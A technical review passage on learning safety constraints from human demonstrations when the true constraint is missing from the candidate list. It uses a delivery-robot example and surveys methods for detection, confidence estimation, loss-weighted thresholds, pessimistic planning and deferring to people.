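The most direct test is to look for behavior that the model predicts often but nobody shows. The learned model predicts the second wet-floor route for 28.6% of deliveries. If the model were correct, the probability that 9 deliveries would all avoid that route would be (5/7)⁹, or 0.048, so its absence is significant at the 5% level. With this test, unlike the other two, the designer also learns where to look for the missing constraint.

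The calculation assumes that the designer chose the route in advance. Someone who checks every route and reports the most suspicious absence is more likely to find a significant one by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of places searched. With four routes, an absence must have a probability below 1.25%, which takes 14 deliveries. With 100 regions it takes 23, so searching widely requires few extra deliveries if the missing behaviour should have been common. If the model predicts a region for only 2% of runs, its absence becomes significant after 149 demonstrations when that region is tested alone, and after 377 when correcting for 100 regions.

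Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary, especially when regions overlap and tend to be empty together. The designer can instead simulate datasets from the learned model and find the most heavily predicted route missing from each one. The designer then checks how often that route is predicted at least as heavily as the one missing from the real data. For the robot, this method needs 11 deliveries instead of 14.

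Like the check, selection relies on behaviour that the model predicts but the demonstrations lack. However, selection is limited to behaviour that some candidate would forbid, while the check can cover any recorded region, including ones that no candidate describes.

The record therefore has to contain more detail than the candidates' features. Suppose the designer logged only whether each delivery used the loading bay, the central zone or the narrow aisle. The carpet and the second wet-floor route would both appear as "central zone". The model predicts that 57% of deliveries use this zone, and 40% actually do, so every entry the model predicts still appears in the log. The designer would need about 33 deliveries to detect the lower share. With the soft penalties, which match the logged shares exactly, there would be no difference to detect.

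| Test | Deliveries needed after "no loading bay" | Deliveries needed after three soft penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 33 | Never detects it |
| KL divergence over four routes | 12 | 15 |
| Absence of the second wet-floor route | 9 | 14 |
| Share of deliveries in the central zone | 33 | Never detects it |

None of these tests can detect the absence of behavior that the nominal model does not predict, such as taking a route the designer left out of the model.

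### Estimating how well any hypothesis explains a person

Bobu and colleagues developed a way for a robot arm to detect when none of its candidates explains a person's behaviour. The robot learns the person's preferences as weights on features such as the distance to a laptop. Most methods fix in advance β, the measure of how closely people follow their reward, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If some set of weights explains a demonstration well, the posterior favours those weights with a high β. If no set does, the most probable β is low for every set, because a vague prediction fits the demonstration better than a confident wrong one. The robot can flag the demonstration when the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights.

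They call this value situational confidence. Doubling the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged, so they give every weight vector the same length to make the values of β comparable. They use 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compare each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories. They recommend choosing the threshold from a few simulated demonstrations because β has no universal scale.

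Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The most probable β was about 100 for the best single demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, because the other two came too close to the laptop. The weights inferred from all 12 were still right.

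When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the robot's features, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β, as it should to trigger an alarm. From a different starting position, however, some people who avoided their bodies also kept clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Others passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence was fairly low, but the posterior still slightly favoured the laptop. The laptop acted as a stand-in for the body, just as the loading bay does for the wet floor, so the alarm depended on a few demonstrations in which people avoided their bodies but not the laptop.

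A fourth experiment nearly produced a false alarm. People tried to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the robot's candidate features. The robot's mathematical version of this goal was to push the cup down immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. The robot's inference was uncertain with one demonstration, but it identified the right feature from all 12 together.

Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot finds the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

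β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. If the person pushes straight down and the robot knows about height, little effort is wasted and β is high. If the person is turning the cup upright and the robot knows only about height, most of the push looks wasted and β is low. The robot then multiplies its usual learning step by the probability that the correction concerned something it knows about.

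To calibrate that probability, they recorded corrections from 12 more people and varied which features the robot knew. Estimated confidence was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people compared the method with one that treats every correction as meaningful. The new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour when corrections concerned an unknown feature (p = 0.001), and the two methods did equally well when the feature was known. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but did not rate it differently on whether the robot had understood or completed the task.

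### When careful people look careless

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of human noise. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) applies the same idea to a robot that helps a person steer an arm. The robot learns a new goal when none of its known goals explains the person's commands. The paper reports the same weakness, since a person whose commands are very noisy can seem to be pursuing a new goal when they are pursuing a known one.

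In the delivery robot example, obeying the missing rule makes people look completely indifferent to reward. Suppose the robot has learned "no loading bay" and then estimates β from rule-abiding deliveries. The two routes through the central zone have the highest remaining rewards, but people take them only 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected if they chose among the four routes at random. The best estimate is therefore β = 0, the lowest possible value, although the demonstrators' true β is 1.

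More detailed observations can separate the two explanations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expert with a different noise level behaves exactly like one with a rescaled reward. Rescaling keeps equal rewards equal, so every value of β predicts equal traffic on the carpet and the second wet-floor route, which have the same nominal reward. If the first five deliveries through the central zone all use the carpet, the probability of that is 1/32, or about 3%, under any β. The designer can then conclude that carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation without knowing how careless the demonstrators were.

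This comparison does not rule out a wrong reward, because people may just dislike the second route. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that one generally cannot infer both a person's reward and how they act on it from behaviour alone. Separating the causes therefore takes either an assumption or evidence from outside the original task.

### Changing the task

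Behaviour recorded when the suspected rule does not apply can provide outside evidence. Stocking and colleagues set the simulated car's reward and its driver's noise level to match how the person drove when not trying to avoid an obstacle. A later swerve is then hard to attribute to the driver's usual imprecision. For the delivery robot, the designer could record the same people on days when the floor is dry.

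Another is to increase the reward that demonstrators lose by avoiding something. Someone with a mild dislike will give in if the reward is high enough, but someone obeying a hard constraint will not. The table shows how often different demonstrators would use the second wet-floor route in three situations, assuming that the loading bay is closed and that each dislike is equivalent to losing 3 units of reward.

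| Demonstrator | Wet floor | Dry floor | Wet floor, 4 extra units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the wet-floor rule | 0% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Dislikes getting wet | 2% | 28.6% | 52% |
| Dislikes this route | 2% | 2% | 52% |
| Chooses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Has a cart that cannot take this route | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the original conditions, the rule and either dislike produce almost the same behavior. With the extra reward, there would be only a 2.5% chance that all five deliveries avoided the route if people merely disliked it. However, the test rules out only dislikes that are weak compared with the reward. It would not rule out a dislike worth 20 units, though a penalty that large is almost equivalent to a ban.

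Offering people a larger reward to cross a wet floor also tempts them to act unsafely. A simulator removes the danger, but people may take risks there that they would refuse in the real building. It is safer to look for ordinary tasks in which the route people avoid is already much quicker.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates the choice of tasks. Its algorithm repeatedly picks new start and goal positions for demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about where the constraint lies. This helps locate a boundary that its model can represent, but a learner may be certain about every candidate and still lack the right one. A designer searching for a missing rule should therefore also choose tasks whose predicted paths cross the suspicious region.

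### Asking the demonstrator

By asking a question, a robot can learn in a minute what would otherwise take dozens of deliveries. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that works out which features a person taught badly and asks about them. Features tend to vary little between demonstrations when people attend to them, and a lot when they don't. The robot simulates policies that take a feature into account and policies that ignore it, then checks which group's variance is closer to the person's. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations, because the data alone cannot show whether the person was indifferent or just distracted.

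Twelve people gave a real robot arm corrective demonstrations under three conditions. When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, the reward it learned improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by about as much (0.016) when it only showed people its current behaviour. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test how people respond when it names the wrong one.

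*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the badly taught ones and asks questions that compare them. In simulations of 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the learned reward was on average 13% better than with standard questions after five answers and 11% better after ten. In a study with 12 people, discarding the unreliable information and naming the uncertain feature each improved the result, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

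The choices also required far less physical effort than guiding the arm, with an average rating of 3.8 against 31.7 from a separate group of 12. But if the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature, it discards good information about that feature and does worse until new answers replace that information.

Both methods assume that the important features are already on the list. If no feature describes water, the robot never asks about it and can't distinguish two trajectories that differ only in how wet the floor is. The test for absent behaviour supports a more open question: "The model predicted that people would take this route about a quarter of the time, but nobody has. Why not?" Because this question is about a place rather than a feature, the answer can introduce a rule that the designer hadn't imagined. People may still give a wrong reason, especially for habits, so it remains useful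 to check their answers by changing the task.

The variance test could also help with unlisted features if the designer records more quantities than the candidates use. A quantity that varies under the learned model but hardly varies among the demonstrators is a possible constraint. Contact with the wet floor is an extreme case because the model predicts it in 28.6% of deliveries and it never occurs among the demonstrators.

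### What to do after an alarm

The most useful response is to add candidates that describe the unexplained absence and run the selection again. For the delivery robot, a candidate that forbids only the second wet-floor route would bring the residual to zero, but that wouldn't identify why the route is avoided. The route might also pass a glass door or a sleeping guard dog, and a candidate based on either would fit equally well. Because any candidate written to explain an absence will pass a test on the data that revealed it, the designer needs new demonstrations, preferably from a place where the possible reasons would lead to different routes.

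Until someone finds the reason, the robot needs a temporary policy. Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses to low confidence, including stopping to ask for clarification and ignoring the input. Ignoring the input suits a robot whose existing behaviour is acceptable, such as an arm that would otherwise continue a safe task. It can be the worst choice for a constraint learner, because a delivery robot that ignored its demonstrations would return to the nominal model and cross the wet floor in half of its deliveries.

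A more cautious robot would use only routes that someone has demonstrated. Ten rule-abiding deliveries have a 94% chance of including all three safe routes. This restriction does little harm in a small building, but on a new task there may be no demonstrated route.

A learner can also stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that may halt partway through a run when the environment has changed, and extends the analysis to experts whose policy is not in the learner's class. It measures misfit as the probability that a policy departs from the expert at least once in a run, using the higher of the probabilities for the original and new environments. The benchmark is the policy in the class with the lowest such probability. A policy that differs from the expert in 1% of steps, independently, would depart at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. A robot that halted at every such departure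 would seldom finish a long task, so the designer also has to consider the effect of false alarms. Halting must also be safe, as it is for a delivery robot in a corridor but not for a car on a motorway.

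## Weighing too many constraints against too few

A designer who knows that the candidate list is incomplete still has to decide which constraints the robot should obey. Forbidding too much lowers the robot's reward, because it makes needless detours and cannot complete some tasks. Kim and colleagues' spurious maze walls, for example, would have blocked more than half of the tasks. If the designer forbids too little, the robot may cause the harm that the true constraint was meant to prevent, such as a wet parcel or an injured passer-by.

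An unneeded constraint is also easier to correct than a missing one, because it causes needless detours again and again, and someone will probably notice them. A missed hazard may go unnoticed until the first accident, and some accidents are irreversible. The total variation distance doesn't reflect this difference, so the designer has to specify separately how bad each error is.

### A threshold for imposing a constraint

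Let p be the probability that a candidate is a real rule. Imposing it when it isn't real costs L_extra, and leaving it out when it is real costs L_miss. The expected cost of imposing the candidate is (1 − p)L_extra, and the expected cost of leaving it out is pL_miss. The designer should therefore impose it when

p > L_extra / (L_extra + L_miss).

With losses of 1 and 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If an accident would also destroy a robot with 1,000 deliveries left, each worth 1, the loss is at least 1,000 and the threshold drops to 0.1%.

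The probability p can come from a posterior over constraints. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, infers such a posterior from demonstrated trajectories. Suppose the delivery robot already obeys "no loading bay", and the designer gives "no narrow aisle" a prior probability of 1%. The learned model predicts that 21.4% of deliveries will use the aisle. If ten deliveries all avoid it, the odds of a ban rise by a factor of 11 and p reaches 10%, well above the threshold. Three deliveries that all avoided the aisle would have been enough to bring p to the threshold.

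### Where the displaced deliveries go

This p depends on the list being adequate, because the posterior assumes that the true constraints are some combination of the candidates. The rule also assumes that the losses from different candidates add up. Both assumptions fail in the delivery building, where a spurious ban on the aisle raises wet-floor crossings from 28.6% of runs to 36.4%. At a loss of 50 per crossing, the ban adds an average of 3.9 to the loss per run.

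To include this effect, we can express every loss per run. If each delivery displaced from the aisle loses 1 unit, L_extra is 0.21. If each use of a truly forbidden aisle would cost 50, L_miss is 10.7. Their ratio hasn't changed, so the simple threshold is still 2%. Now let D be the extra harm elsewhere, here 3.9. The robot causes this harm whether or not the aisle ban is real, so the condition becomes

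p > (L_extra + D) / (L_extra + L_miss),

which is 38%. The designer's 10% passes the first test and fails the second. Nobody can calculate D exactly without knowing the hidden hazard, but even a rough guess changes the decision. If the designer thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden hazard this large, the expected D is 0.39 and the threshold is 5.5%.

The same reasoning shows when an extra constraint helps. Suppose it removes a share m of what the robot currently does, a share s of that removed behaviour is hazardous, and the robot currently violates the true rule at rate v. The violation rate then changes by

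m(v − s) / (1 − m).

For the aisle, s is zero, so violations rise. For "no central zone", s is one half and v is 28.6%, so violations fall. The table shows how each choice affects a robot as noisy as the demonstrators, with the perimeter route's reward set to zero.

| Constraints imposed | Runs that cross the wet floor | Harm per run, at 50 per crossing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25.0 | 0.32 |
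| No loading bay | 28.6% | 14.3 | 0.16 |
| No loading bay and no narrow aisle | 36.4% | 18.2 | 0.21 |
| No central zone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The true rule | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

Closing the aisle raises the average reward, because the route through the aisle had a below-average reward, but it also raises the harm. An engineer who monitored only reward would mistake the spurious constraint for an improvement.

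The inclusion rule also gives the wrong answer for "no central zone". Demonstrators cross the carpet, so the probability that this candidate is a real hard rule is zero, and the rule rejects it. But using it instead of "no loading bay" would prevent 14.3 units of harm per run and lose only 0.16 in reward. "No loading bay" is never the best of the four options on the designer's list. The robot does better with no constraints if the harm from a crossing is below about 0.65, and better with "no central zone" if the harm is above that. The designer should therefore compare what the robot would do under each set of constraints, as well as ask which candidates are true.

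The harm from a spurious constraint depends on how the robot chooses its routes. With β = 10, the robot rarely uses the aisle anyway, so closing it raises crossings only from 47.3% to 48.6%, a loss of 0.65 per run. If a robot always takes its best route, closing any other route has no effect. But if its best route is the carpet, which is slightly better than the second wet-floor route, a spurious ban on the carpet sends it across the wet floor on every delivery.

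The harm arises because the robot replaces a forbidden route with another. Suppose instead that it chooses a route from the nominal model and hands the delivery to a person whenever that route is forbidden. Under "no loading bay", it hands over 30% of deliveries and crosses the wet floor on 20%. Adding "no narrow aisle" raises the handovers to 45% and leaves the crossings at 20%. If handing over is safe, an extra constraint can then add time but can never increase harm.

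### Adjusting the selection threshold

The simplest way to favour one error over the other is to change the stopping threshold. Scobee and Sastry noted that lowering it can reduce missed hazards but add more spurious constraints. This works only if the list contains candidates that cover the hazards.

However, the threshold depends only on how much traffic a candidate explains, not on the designer's losses. A ban on stepping off a loading dock and a ban on walking over a rug need the same improvement in fit. We can include the losses by rewriting the inclusion rule in terms of fit. With losses of 1 and 50, the posterior odds have to exceed 1/50. A candidate with a prior probability of 1% then needs a total gain in log-likelihood of only 0.68 nats over all the demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, that is 0.007 nats each, compared with the 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used. For the dock,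 the designer could set a larger L_miss and accept even weaker evidence.

Neither version can close the second wet-floor route. The only candidate that covers it is "no central zone", which a single carpet delivery eliminates at any threshold. The threshold affects only the surviving candidates, and here a stricter one can be safer. If demonstrators always avoid the aisle out of habit, banning it gains 0.24 nats per delivery, while "no loading bay" gains 0.36. A threshold of 0.3 rejects the aisle ban and keeps "no loading bay", so the robot crosses the wet floor on 28.6% of runs instead of 36.4%.

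### Choosing a level of confidence

The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, CA-ICRL, takes a confidence level from the designer and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability. A designer who asks for 90% confidence rather than 70% accepts more unnecessary restrictions in exchange for fewer missed hazards.

CA-ICRL estimates the fraction of people who would judge a given trajectory safe. It represents uncertainty about this fraction with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration, and each comparison adds a fractional count for or against safety. At 90% confidence, the trajectory's score is the value that the true fraction exceeds with probability 90%.

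For example, with two full counts in favour and none against, the score is 0.46, while the distribution's average is 0.75. With 20 counts in favour, the score is 0.90 and the average is 0.95. The constraint therefore starts strict and relaxes as evidence accumulates. Training alternates between adjusting the network to make the demonstrations likely and finding a policy that earns the most reward under the current scores.

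The researchers tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots with random disturbances, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of runs broke the true constraint for four of the robots. The exception was a pendulum on a cart, where moving towards the forbidden side earns more reward and every method tested did poorly. On a simulated walker with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both violations and reward at each step. The researchers found that 70% to 80% gave the best balance between the two.

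More demonstrations recovered some of the lost reward. At 80% confidence, the walker earned more with 300 demonstrations than with 100, while violations stayed below 20%. If the policy earns too little at the required confidence, the designer has too few demonstrations and should collect more.

The violation rate tests the confidence level only indirectly. A constraint that is slightly too loose may still lead to few violations, and a strict one does not help if the policy breaks it. The researchers also note that the method needs a known reward and experts who never make mistakes, and that it cannot guarantee that the policy will never violate the true constraint.

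Every true constraint in these tests limited position, speed or distance to another car, and a network that takes those quantities as input can represent such limits. Liu and colleagues classify CA-ICRL among methods for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment. CA-ICRL's confidence level addresses this shortage of data, which is a different problem from a missing constraint.

Suppose the network's only input is whether a delivery uses the bay, the central zone or the aisle, so it must give the carpet and the second wet-floor route the same score. Suppose also that each carpet delivery adds one count in favour, and that the robot may use any route scoring at least 0.8. The robot may then use the wet-floor route after the tenth carpet delivery at 90% confidence, or after the twentieth at 99%. Requiring more confidence keeps both the hazardous route and the harmless carpet off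 limits for longer, but enough safe demonstrations will always permit both, so the promised confidence does not hold when the true constraint is missing.

### Planning for the worst plausible constraint

A more cautious planner can enter only the states that Chou and colleagues label certainly safe. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) found that this region is often too small or too disconnected for the robot to reach its goal. In a home full of obstacles, a few demonstrations leave most of the space uncertain.

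An alternative is to give a probability to each constraint that is consistent with the demonstrations. The robot plans a path that balances efficiency against the chance of a violation, then updates the probabilities as its sensors detect obstacles. In a simulated maze, a quadrotor had five demonstrations that revealed five obstacles but little about their sizes. The new planner reached the goal with an average control effort of 1.28. A planner that stayed in space known to be safe used 6.29, about five times as much. An optimistic planner used 5.51 because it explored a probable dead end.

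Optimism was more dangerous in another test, where the quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight around an uncertain obstacle. The new planner averaged 0.54 constraint violations per trial, compared with 9.10 for a planner that avoided only the states already known to be unsafe. In both comparisons, the researchers drew the true constraint from the new planner's candidate set. The results therefore support planning with uncertainty when the set contains the true constraint, but provide little evidence about what happens when the true constraint is missing.

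A third test did include a missing constraint. A robot arm had learned about part of a storage rack, which it represented as one box, and then bumped into another box that nobody had modelled. No single box fit both the demonstrations and the contact, so the method added a second box and planned a wider path. The arm reached the goal after moving its joints a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and 143.31 for an optimistic planner. The recovery is encouraging, but the arm learned about the obstacle by hitting it, so the correction would come too late for a hazard that allows no second attempt.

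Bayesian versions of worst-case planning ignore hypotheses that the data make very unlikely. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their combined posterior probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. When a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor act.

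Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event of a given kind that has not happened before, even if its designers cannot describe the event. This would be a strong answer to the problem of a missing constraint, but the proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. That assumption is nearly harmless if the models include every environment that a computer could approximate, but no real computer can carry out the calculations this requires. A practical list of models may omit the true environment, in which case the proof does not apply.

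*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar check on single actions. The check multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the harm prediction of the theory with the largest product. Suppose one theory has a probability of 98% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a probability of 2% and predicts a 90% chance. The weighted average is 1.9%, but the second theory has the larger product, so the check treats the risk as 90% and rejects the action.

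With enough independent data, this figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm if the true theory had a nonzero prior probability. If its prior was zero, the posterior concentrates on the closest available theories, as Bengio and colleagues note, and the guarantee applies to those theories instead. In the delivery building, the closest theory is "no loading bay", which gives the second wet-floor route a harm probability of zero.

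This kind of caution also fades with experience. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a risk-averse agent on average undervalues its options by an amount that grows with its risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulate. This is sensible when data bring the agent closer to the truth, but when the true constraint is missing from the candidates, the agent loses its caution just the same as it settles on the best wrong one. With the soft penalties that BICRL fits to the robot's candidates, about 90 deliveries would typically make "no loading bay" 19 times as probable as its nearest rival, which would leave an agent that is pessimistic at the 95% level with almost no uncertainty to guard against.

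### Reserving probability for "none of these"

Giving an agent an explicit option to say that no candidate is right can keep it cautious. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) includes this option in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth answer, "an option not listed here". If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, several answers may be plausible.

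KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which answers to keep. This method calibrates a model's confidence on past cases with known answers. For each case, it calculates one minus the model's confidence in the correct answer. With 400 cases and a target of 95%, the basic method takes the 381st smallest of these scores as a cutoff. In a new case, it keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person, who can choose one, supply a missing action or stop the robot.

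The kept answers include the correct one at least 95% of the time, even if the language model's confidence scores are badly miscalibrated. This guarantee still holds when the list is incomplete, because "an option not listed here" counts as the correct answer when nothing else fits. But it requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and the promised success rate also requires the person to answer correctly. A constraint learner would need hundreds of tasks for which someone already knew the true constraint, including tasks where it was missing from the list. The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks. If each failure carries a penalty of 50, a 5% failure rate can still mean an average penalty of 2.5 per task, and all the failures may fall on the most dangerous tasks.

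Without such a collection of tasks, the designer can reserve some prior probability for a hypothesis that predicts very little. In the delivery robot example, suppose the designer gives "no loading bay" a prior of 95% and gives the other 5% to "none of these", a hypothesis under which every split of traffic among the five routes is equally likely. If the deliveries follow the usual shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the probability of "none of these" changes as follows.

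| Deliveries observed | Probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

If the penalty is 1 per delivery for deferring to a person and 14.3 for continuing with the missed hazard, the robot should defer once the probability that the true constraint is missing from its candidate set exceeds 1/14.3, or 7%. It would reach that threshold by the 20th delivery with a prior of 5%, and by the 40th with a prior of 0.1%. The exact prior matters much less than whether it is above zero, because no amount of data can raise a prior of zero.

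This rule misses fewer hazards but causes more interruptions, and it leaves the harmless routes open for people to use. It still depends on what the robot records. If the carpet and the second wet-floor route look identical in the log, evidence for "none of these" builds up much more slowly. A habit or a wrong reward can also raise the probability of "none of these", though asking a person is a reasonable response in those cases too.

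The person may not know the answer either. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never carry out. Asking the person to do the delivery is therefore safer than asking whether the robot's plan looks safe.

### How much caution

The best argument for caution is that an unknown hazard may be much worse than anything in the designer's estimates, while the drawbacks of a detour are usually known and limited. Caution also gives people time to find the missing rule. But a spurious constraint can push the robot towards the hazard, and a robot that refuses too many tasks may lead people to switch its constraints off. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

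These arguments apply to different kinds of caution. Adding doubtful candidate constraints is risky when the robot responds by choosing another unexamined route. Preferring what people have demonstrated is safer because no one has to name the hazard. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) builds this preference into the values an agent learns for its actions. Training raises the values of demonstrated actions and keeps those of actions in undemonstrated states lower on average, while still helping the agent return to safety if it strays.

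For the delivery robot, this would favour the carpet, aisle and perimeter over the wet floor, even though no candidate constraint mentions water. The robot would also avoid any harmless shortcut that nobody had shown it. The ranking holds only on average, so it does not rule out every dangerous action. If nobody has demonstrated a route for a task, every option is doubtful, and the robot should hand the delivery over if it can.
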